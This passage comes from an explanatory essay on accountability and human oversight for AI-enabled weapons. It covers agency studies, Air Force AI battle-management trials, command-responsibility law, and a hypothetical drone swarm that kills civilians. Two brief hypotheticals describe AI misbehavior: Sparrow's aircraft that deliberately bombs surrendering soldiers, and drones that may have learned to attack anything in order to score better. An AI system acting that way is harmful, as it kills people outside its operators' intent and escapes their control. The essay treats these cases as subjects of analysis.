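Orders may also affect this feeling. Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, studied soldiers and civilians without using AI. Sense of agency is the feeling of being the author of one's own actions. People tend to exaggerate it when asked, so the researchers measured it indirectly. When a person presses a key and hears a tone a moment later, the delay usually seems shorter if the person chose to press the key. A longer estimate of the delay therefore suggests a weaker sense of agency.

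The participants worked in pairs. One could give the other a painful electric shock for a little money, and later they swapped roles. In some rounds the person at the keyboard chose freely, and in others an experimenter gave the order.

The first study compared 39 civilian students with 38 first-year cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. The civilians showed a weaker sense of agency under orders than when they chose freely. The cadets showed no clear difference, because their sense of agency was already low when they were free to choose. It made no difference whether a captain in uniform or a scientist in civilian clothes gave the orders.

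The second study compared 28 first-year cadets, 27 privates, and 30 senior cadets who had trained as officers for about five years. Privates resembled the first-year cadets, although they had served about as long as the senior cadets. Like the civilians, senior cadets had a stronger sense of agency when they chose freely than when they followed orders. Caspar and colleagues suggest that routinely following orders can make a free choice feel like another order, and that training people to take responsibility for their actions may reverse this.

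The evidence for that reversal is weak. When they chose freely, the senior cadets differed significantly from the privates, who had much less education, but not from the first-year cadets. The study compared different people at different stages instead of following the same people through training, and the researchers call their conclusion tentative. They also checked whether cadets with a weak sense of agency drop out before they become seniors, which could have explained the result. But the first-year cadets who later stayed had a weaker sense of agency than those who left.

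If rank has this effect, armies have reason to worry about whom they rely on to stop a bad strike. The operator who launches the munition may be a private, while the commander who drew the search area is an officer. The operator might see the farm truck first, yet feel a weaker sense of agency over what happens next. It is unknown whether that would make the operator slower to object. Caspar and colleagues could not test whether a stronger sense of agency helps people refuse an order, because almost nobody in the experiment disobeyed.

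### The Air Force's trials

The US Air Force has tested AI with working crews instead of students. In 2025 it held three two-week trials in Las Vegas, known as DASH, for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. Six companies and a team of military programmers wrote software during each of the last two trials, and the Air Force compared crews with and without it. The task in July was to choose a weapon for each target, and in September it was to plan whole courses of action, such as a bomber's route with its refueling and escorts.

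| Trial | Software | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| July: choose weapons | About 8 seconds and 10 options | About 16 minutes and 3 options |
| September: plan courses of action | Under 1 minute; 97% of the best tool's plans viable | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans viable |

The July figures in the table come from a Space Force general interviewed for The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The September figures come from an official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026).

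Speed is the best-supported result, though officials differ on how large the gain was. Cutting 16 minutes to eight seconds is a 120-fold improvement, but the colonel in charge spoke of "sixteen-fold" in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). He may have been counting more of the process than the software's calculation. The time taken to generate an option does not include the time a person needs to judge it.

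The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the software's accuracy in July as on par with people's. One tool's recommendations were valid only about 70 percent of the time, though the Air Force estimated that a single fix would have raised this above 90 percent. At the same error rate, generating more options produces more bad ones. If 70 percent are valid, ten options include three bad ones on average, while three options include about one. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. The software ranked these solutions, but the ranking helps a crew only if it places the bad ones near the bottom.

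The September figures compare the best tool, at 97 percent, with typical people, at 48 percent. With several teams competing, the best tool would look good even if the average one were mediocre, and Henley gives no average. It is also unclear who judged whether the plans were viable and whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine.

Weather also makes the two trials harder to compare. The general said that in July the software could propose an infrared-guided weapon on a day too cloudy for the weapon to work. September's results were more impressive, but that trial did not fully test this weakness because the simulation could not fully include weather. Staff added effects such as airfield closures by hand.

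The crews' trust rose as they used the software. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, initially a skeptic, told Henley that some of the plans were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Her trust may have been well calibrated, since she expected to finish the work herself. The programmers had also sat beside the battle managers in July and changed the tools to suit them, which few units in the field can expect. Air Force researchers collected data on the crews' performance and workload, but the public accounts omit the most useful number for human oversight, which is how often a crew caught a bad recommendation or accepted one.

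The Air Force has continued these experiments. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reported faster decisions again in July 2026, and *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) described another round in September.

### Teams with a real hierarchy

No known published experiment gives a military team with a real chain of command both good and bad AI advice and records who speaks up. The West Point cadets worked alone, with no commander, no rules of engagement and no pressure from headquarters to destroy a target by a deadline. The Belgian drone pilots also decided for themselves, and Caspar's participants received orders but no advice from a machine. The Air Force used real crews but has published nothing about how their members challenged one another.

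Individual results may not carry over to a team of an operator and a commander. If each would accept a wrong label one time in 12, and their errors were independent, both would accept it only one time in 144. But if each assumes the other has checked, they may catch fewer errors than one careful person would. On the Vincennes, an officer called out that the plane might be commercial, and the captain heard him but still fired.

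*Only giving orders?* examined the sense of agency in people who give commands and people who receive them, but did not involve AI. The introduction to *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, notes that most earlier research examined only short encounters and all-or-nothing dilemmas. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* found that the rank people assign to a machine affects how much they trust and blame it. Officers might therefore respond differently to software introduced as a junior assistant than to software presented as speaking for headquarters.

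Kahn and colleagues propose experiments with teams for another reason, which is that testing people one at a time can't distinguish automation bias from obedience to standing procedures. A soldier may follow bad advice because the procedures require it, and then the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote them. The researchers also want to test sergeants, mid-career officers and members of the other services.

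Researchers could run a simple experiment of this kind by giving 60 teams the munition's task in a simulator. In each team, an officer would draw the search area and a soldier would watch the video. The software would sometimes mislabel a truck as a radar. In half the teams, the officer would announce beforehand that intelligence had confirmed radars in the valley, and in the other half the officer would make no announcement. The researchers could then count how often soldiers noticed the error, how often they reported it, and how often officers called off the attack.

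## Who answers when an AI-enhanced weapon does wrong

If neither the soldier nor the officer stops a mistaken attack, someone still has to answer for it. A court needs proof of a crime before it can punish that person. A general who has lost confidence in an officer can remove them with much less proof. Relatives of the dead may mostly want an explanation or compensation.

Responsibility is hard to assign in the case of the scattering tanks that Just Security described, because everyone involved can blame someone else. Suppose a reconnaissance drone finds nine tanks parked together near a village. Twenty minutes later, a brigade commander sends a swarm of twelve drones against that formation and sets a search area five kilometers across. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The software treats any tracked vehicle in the area as part of the original group. The drones destroy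 four tanks and a bulldozer that was clearing a road, killing its driver and two people walking behind it.

If everyone honestly and reasonably believed that the drones would attack only tanks, the deaths may be a tragic mistake rather than a war crime. If the attack did break the law of war, it is unclear, according to Just Security, whether the doctrine of command responsibility would apply to the commander who approved the original target.

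### What command responsibility requires

The modern doctrine goes back to the 1945 trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, the Japanese commander in the Philippines, according to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025). Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, identifies three elements that its various versions share:

- The accused was the superior of the people who committed the crime.
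- The accused knew about the crime, or had enough information that they should have known.
- The accused failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime or punish it.

The *Rome Statute*, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, holds military commanders to the "should have known" standard. The United States has not joined the court, so an American officer would more likely face an American court-martial.

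The doctrine is demanding, but it does not make commanders liable for everything their subordinates do. According to the ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, a court may not simply presume that a superior knew of a crime, and superiors need only take the steps within their power. However, those who fail to keep themselves informed can still be liable. Under rulings quoted by the Case Matrix Network, a commander who failed to prevent a crime he could have prevented cannot make up for it by punishing the culprits later.

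This fits an ordinary case well. If the brigade's soldiers had shot at villagers for a week and the commander had ignored the reports, a prosecutor would know what to prove.

### Why a drone is not a subordinate

Spadaro argues that the doctrine cannot treat the swarm as the commander's subordinate. A superior must have "effective control", the practical ability to prevent or punish crimes. In the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, judges at the International Criminal Court listed signs of such control, including the power to promote, remove and discipline members of a force. Nobody can discipline a drone or hand it over to a prosecutor. The brigade commander can recall the drones or shrink their search area, but commanders make similar decisions about every weapon they have.

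The drones also commit no crime, because a war crime usually requires intent and knowledge, which a machine cannot have. The operator, who watched the swarm and believed it was hunting tanks, may lack them too. The commander can be held responsible for a subordinate's crime only if a subordinate committed one.

The legal scholars Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias think the outward act should be enough. They point out that a superior may still be liable when a human subordinate has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity. Spadaro replies that such excuses are exceptional among people, whereas a machine never has a guilty mind. Spadaro's seems the better reading of current law, though courts could change it.

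Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want courts to treat AI systems as "digital subordinates". A commander's duty to train soldiers would become a duty to make sure the software is properly designed and tested, and the duty to intervene would become a duty to monitor and halt it. They accept that punishing software makes no sense, so courts would punish people instead. Developers, procurement officers and operators could all count as commanders of the system.

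This proposal is attractive because "should have known" is much easier to prove than intent. But it stretches the idea of command a long way. The doctrine depends on a commander's power to stop the wrongdoing, and the engineer who wrote the rule about tracked vehicles three years earlier had no power to stop the swarm that afternoon. Spadaro also objects that it would be unfair to make people criminally liable for machines they could neither predict nor punish. A legislature that wants to punish careless weapons engineers could pass a law against that carelessness, without treating the engineers as commanders.

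### After the first mistake

The doctrine becomes more useful after a weapon has malfunctioned. Spadaro writes that a first malfunction may not amount to a war crime by the operator, but it puts the operator and superior on notice. Suppose the brigade learns on Monday why the drones hit the bulldozer. If an operator knowingly launches the same swarm near another village on Tuesday, the commander may be liable for failing to prevent a crime. To avoid liability, the commander might have to ground the swarm until engineers fix it.

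This makes reporting very important. If the video ends when a drone explodes and nobody visits the road, the brigade is never on notice. The commander's duty to stay informed should count against an officer who deliberately avoids finding out.

The degree of certainty required of the operator is a further problem. Judges at the International Criminal Court have interpreted its usual standard as virtual certainty that something will happen. Suppose one in ten of the vehicles that the swarm attacks after a formation scatters is civilian. If the errors are independent, a mission that attacks five vehicles has a 41 percent chance of hitting at least one civilian vehicle (1 − 0.9⁵). That risk is frightening but far below virtual certainty. Over twenty such missions, the chance rises above 99.99 percent. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court to consider the missions together and to treat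 a known error rate as intent to attack civilians.

Some rules set a lower standard. The grave breaches listed in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions require a "wilful" act, which the Red Cross, in its commentary, takes to include recklessness. An operator who knew about the one-in-ten rate and launched anyway might well be reckless. Autonomous weapons have revived an old dispute over whether recklessness is enough for a war crime, as Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) explain in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

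### Liability for the order itself

A prosecutor can also ignore the drones' supposed rank and charge the commander for the commander's own actions. Bo and colleagues write that people who use an autonomous weapon could face trial if they intend to hit civilians or know that it will cause excessive civilian harm. If the commander wanted to empty the village and used the tanks as a pretext, the drones' autonomy would be no defense.

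A strike in Gaza shows that AI may change little about accountability. In late 2023 Israel used an experimental AI tool that analyzed intercepted calls to estimate where Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander, was hiding. Scharf and Bazzy, drawing on press reports, write that officers approved the strike despite warnings that killing him would require destroying several apartment buildings. The strike killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. By this account, people knew roughly what the bombs would do, so a court could ask whether the expected deaths were excessive without having to understand the software. Scharf and Bazzy nonetheless present the case as one in which AI complicates accountability.

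Scharf and Bazzy also propose accessory liability for people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful results more likely. This fits the tank case better than their idea of digital subordinates, because it depends on what each person knew. A program manager who had read about the tracked-vehicle rule and hidden it from the Army would be a plausible defendant.

Those who plan attacks must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians. This duty fits the tank case best. The commander could have waited for fresh video, drawn a smaller area or ordered the drones home if the formation broke up. Failing to do so may breach the law of war, but Spadaro notes that international law does not make such a breach a crime in itself, so no international court can punish an individual for it. The breach can make the state responsible instead.

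### Discipline, compensation and lawsuits

Armies can punish people who have not committed an international crime. In American military law, dereliction of duty can cover simple neglect, and a general can reprimand an officer or remove one from command without a trial. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, calls the importance of such administrative accountability "overlooked". Some military lawyers argue that autonomous weapons create no accountability gap, because a commander always answers to superiors for the weapons and tactics a unit uses.

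That argument is persuasive for the commander and the operator, but much less so for the others. The swarm's designer works for a company, the tester may be a civilian, and the official who approved the weapon may have left government. Discipline can also be secret or short-lived, as it was after the shootdowns by the USS Gettysburg and the USS Vincennes.

A state can be held responsible without anyone having to find one guilty person. Bo and colleagues explain that a state answers for breaches by any of its agents, whether a soldier or a procurement official. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), thinks it would be hard to attribute a machine's unpredictable actions to a state, but that worry seems overstated when an army has launched the machine on purpose. Bo and colleagues raise the harder question of whether an unintended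 accident breaches the law at all.

States can compensate victims without a judgment on who was at fault, as happened after the shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. In a 1996 settlement, eight years after the shootdown, Washington agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability.

Suppliers are harder to hold liable. Some relatives of the victims also sued the American government and companies that had helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims because they arose from combat. The families of the people beside the bulldozer would probably face the same obstacle in an American court. Mako adds that states often have immunity from such claims and that much of the evidence, such as training data, may be classified. The Army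 could still demand repairs or a refund under its contract, which might worry a supplier more than a lawsuit would.

### The record so far

Mako's article for the Lieber Institute mentions no prosecution over an AI-enabled weapon, and the judgments Spadaro relies on concern people who commanded other people. So the arguments about digital subordinates and guilty minds are still mostly predictions about what judges would do.

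Formal discipline is harder to count because armed forces often keep it private. The Navy replaced the captain of the USS Gettysburg, but not because of an error by machine-learning software. The Pentagon's unpublished findings on the Minab school strike could show whether anyone was removed from their post over it.

### Sparrow's argument for a responsibility gap

Even a perfect system of courts could punish someone only if someone deserved it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that for some weapons nobody would. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. It has made no targeting error. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or wanted to frighten other soldiers. His argument has five steps:

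1. A war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not responsible, unless they were negligent, because an autonomous machine can make choices they neither predicted nor controlled.
3. The commander is not responsible, because the commander's orders influence the machine's choices but do not determine them.
4. The machine is not responsible, because responsibility requires that punishment be possible, and a machine cannot suffer.
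5. It is therefore wrong to use such a machine in war.

The first premise is mainly about respect. Sparrow thinks we treat enemies like vermin if nobody accepts responsibility for killing them, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He allows for accidents in which nobody is at fault. His objection is to weapons that typically leave nobody to hold responsible. (Sparrow later made a separate argument that autonomous weapons show disrespect for enemy soldiers. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply, denies that they differ from accepted weapons in this way.)

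Sparrow compares an autonomous weapon to a child soldier. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes real choices, so the adult who sent the child does not fully control what happens. But the child understands too little to deserve punishment. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to be in a similar position for a long time, acting too independently for us to blame their users but still too limited to be held responsible themselves.

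He argues that requiring a person to approve every shot would avoid the problem only for a while, because combat will become too fast for human approval and enemies will attack the radio links. He also notes that a person who makes the final decision can still depend on a machine. His example is a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to label other aircraft as friends or enemies. The Patriot crew that fired on a British jet four years before he published was in much the same position.

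### Does whoever takes the risk answer for it?

One reply is that commanders who deploy an unpredictable weapon are responsible for what it does precisely because it is unpredictable. People who fire artillery know that some shells will miss, and they answer for the decision to fire. Sparrow accepts this reply for weapons that are autonomous only in the sense that nobody can always predict what they will do. He rejects it for machines that really choose their own targets, though he admits that the difference depends on unsettled questions about free will.

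Sparrow's argument applies to machines that act for reasons of their own, so on his terms the swarm probably creates no responsibility gap. The swarm only applies a rule about tracked vehicles, and sometimes mistakenly applies it to a bulldozer. The commander took a risk with other people's lives, and we can ask whether the risk was reasonable, as we would with artillery. Sparrow's surrender case is about a machine with its own reasons, so it is a poor guide to cases where a vehicle is mislabeled.

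However, the artillery comparison is imperfect because gunners have tables that show how far their shells are likely to scatter. A commander who has no error rate for the swarm in farmland cannot weigh the risk in the same way. If the Army withheld the figure, whoever withheld it shares responsibility for taking the risk. The responsibility stays with the commander if the figure was in a briefing that the commander skipped.

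Someone who accepts the risk that an AI-enhanced weapon will do wrong answers only for taking that risk. Accepting a small chance of killing three people deserves less blame than deciding to kill them. Whether this leaves an accountability gap depends on whether punishment should match the deaths or the decision.

### Sharing responsibility or accepting it in advance

Sparrow considers the programmer, the commander and the machine one at a time and finds that none can be held fully responsible. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that no individual has to be, because the chain of command already distributes responsibility among many people. In the tank case, the commander could answer for the size of the area and a senior official for approving a weapon with that rule in it.

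Shares of responsibility may not add up to much, because each person might have made only a small, forgivable mistake, even though together the mistakes killed three people. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, therefore calls for accountability for the whole system's linked errors, both human and machine. Heller thinks critics exaggerate the accountability gap. The reply objects that comparing human mistakes with machine mistakes makes little sense when every attack combines the two. Holding a whole system accountable works well for compensation and redesign, but it is less clear what blaming a system would mean.

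In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. They call this "blank check" responsibility. For example, an Army general might accept responsibility for the swarm before any brigade receives it, and resign if it kills civilians.

This would guarantee the relatives the name of someone responsible, which is part of what Sparrow thinks they deserve. But the general could not tell them why the drones mistook the bulldozer for a tank, and might have done nothing wrong. The promise would be most valuable before the attack. A general who stood to lose a career, rather than just having to express regret, would have a strong reason to ask what the drones do when a formation scatters.

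### What five people knew

The tank case looks different once we fill in what each person knew. The table adds one plausible set of facts.

| Person | Knew | Could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | The drones attack any tracked vehicle in the area once the formation breaks up | Made the drones return or ask the operator for a new decision |
| Tester | The swarm worked against tanks that stayed together; nobody had tried it near civilian tracked vehicles | Tested that case, or warned in the report that nobody had |
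| Approving official | The Army called the swarm semi-autonomous because an operator selects the formation | Asked what happens if the formation scatters, and sent the weapon to senior review |
| Commander | The sighting was 20 minutes old and a village was nearby | Ordered a fresh look, drawn a smaller area or set a condition for calling off the attack |
| Operator | The tanks had left, and twelve videos were playing at once | Recalled the drones within about 40 seconds, or warned the commander |

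The designer had the most time and knew the most about the cause, but knew nothing about this village, while the operator knew the scene best but had the least time. On these facts, the approving official may deserve more blame than either. By asking a single question, the official would have learned that the software picks new targets, which arguably makes the swarm an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09.

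Small changes to the facts can change who is to blame. If the operator had said, "The formation's gone," and the commander had answered, "Keep going," the commander would have known what the drones were doing and would be much more responsible. If the supplier had added the tracked-vehicle rule in an update without telling the Army, the tester and the official would be largely free of blame. The operator's share also depends on the controls. Spadaro cites research that swarm operators cannot control a swarm as a whole and can only change how individual drones respond to one another or to their surroundings.

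It is also possible that nobody wrote the rule. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) warns that complex systems can behave in ways nobody programmed, which makes it harder to attribute responsibility. The drones might have learned in training that leftover drones score better if they attack something. The designer would then have to say whether anyone had looked for such behavior, as Directive 3000.09 requires testers to do.

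Investigators would need good records to answer these questions. Bo and colleagues point out that digital logs might make some attacks easier to trace than attacks with ordinary weapons, even though the software's reasoning stays obscure. A log could show that the swarm lost the formation at 2:26 p.m. and that the operator received no alert.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that people tend to blame the nearest human operator when an automated system fails, even if that person had little control over it. In Elish's comparison, the operator protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

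She begins with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the system held too much water. Early headlines blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters.

In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, and 228 people died. The stall warning stopped when the plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading, and it came back whenever a pilot began to correct the stall. Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and was starting to replace the parts, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

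Elish's third case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software misclassified the woman, and Uber had disabled the emergency braking that came with the vehicle. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The legal outcome largely fits the theory. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. But video had shown her looking down shortly before the crash, when her job was to watch the road, so she may have been at fault and still have taken more than her fair share of the blame.

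Elish gives a counterexample herself. In the 1980s the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses, and the public blamed the computer and its manufacturer. She suggests that this was partly because the story came out almost two years after the first accident, when investigators had already traced the fault, and partly because the technicians could not see that anything was wrong.

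The military cases fit her theory less well. On Vincennes, the petty officer who wrongly reported a descent was closest to the data, yet the only letter of censure went to a more senior adviser. On Gettysburg, the captain faced the most visible consequence. Military culture expects commanders to answer for their units, which may protect junior operators from some of the blame that civilian operators receive. The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown also attributed much of the responsibility to Patriot's design and training.

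Elish writes mainly about public perceptions, though, and the Vincennes case supports her on that point. People often blame the crew rather than the machine, saying that the crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis, but the evidence doesn't support that account.

In the tank case, the operator could easily become a crumple zone, taking the blame for other people's decisions. The recall button makes it easy to claim that a human was in control, and a soldier's failure to press it is simpler to report than a problem with a rule for tracked vehicles. A fair investigator would ask whether anyone could have watched twelve videos and reacted in 40 seconds. If testers found that most operators could not, the button was never much of a safeguard, and the people who relied on it as one should answer for that.

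### One officer who said it was his decision

In August 2009 Ray Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes what happened about twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was following his patrol. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight.

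Ramos writes that he immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own. He could have blamed the snipers or the intercepts, and he may deserve little blame, since all the information he had supported the same conclusion. By taking responsibility, he still let his commander know at once who had made the decision and whom to ask about it. This is his own recollection, seventeen years later, though it does not flatter him.

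The brigade commander could say the same words about the swarm, and they would be true of the decision to send it and the size of the search area. They would be less true of the choice to attack a bulldozer. Ramos could ask his snipers what they had seen, but the brigade commander may never have heard of the tracked-vehicle rule. An officer who sincerely takes responsibility for that rule could even do harm if the Army then closes the case and leaves it in the software.

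Ramos concludes that people should keep the decision to kill in close ground combat, though he thinks AI that flagged contradictions might have helped him that day. His experience fits this conclusion poorly, because human judgment failed in the setting where he trusts it most. It is better evidence about accountability. One person made one decision using information from people he could question, so it was clear who should answer for it without a theory of shared responsibility.

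### More signatures

After an accident like the bulldozer strike, a government's natural response is to require another approval. This can make responsibility clearer if the new approver decides something that nobody else has decided. For example, a legal adviser who must state whether the drones may hunt single vehicles near a village has a specific job and can be held responsible for doing it badly. Adding a colonel who receives the same slides as the commander does little to clarify who is responsible.

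*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that any accountability gap comes from institutions' choices, not from the technology, and that people may use layers of computation, confidence scores and procedural checks as "moral insulation". Layers of human approval can also insulate people from responsibility. The tester may assume that senior officials will catch anything serious, the officials that the commander will use the weapon carefully, and the commander that an approved weapon will behave as expected. They can all sign off on the weapon without any of them having considered a dangerous flaw.

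Some officers may want more approvals because, as Paul Lushenko suggested, congressional approval may help shield commanders from blame. The Belgian drone experiment gave slight evidence that the machine itself may also shield people a little.

An army could counter this by requiring each person who signs to answer a specific question in writing. The tester would state which conditions nobody had tried, the approving official would state what the drones do after losing their target, and the commander would state the search area and the conditions for calling off the attack. The records that Britain's JSP 936 requires come fairly close to this. Such records would also protect an operator from blame for decisions that other people made months earlier.

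Someone would still have to define the operator's own duty. According to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, Australian targeting doctrine does not settle what standard a soldier must meet when an AI recommends a strike, the software belongs to an ally and the soldier has only seconds to authorize the strike. If the swarm's operator had been Australian and the drones American, neither the soldier nor a later investigator could have looked up how much the soldier had to check in those 40 seconds.
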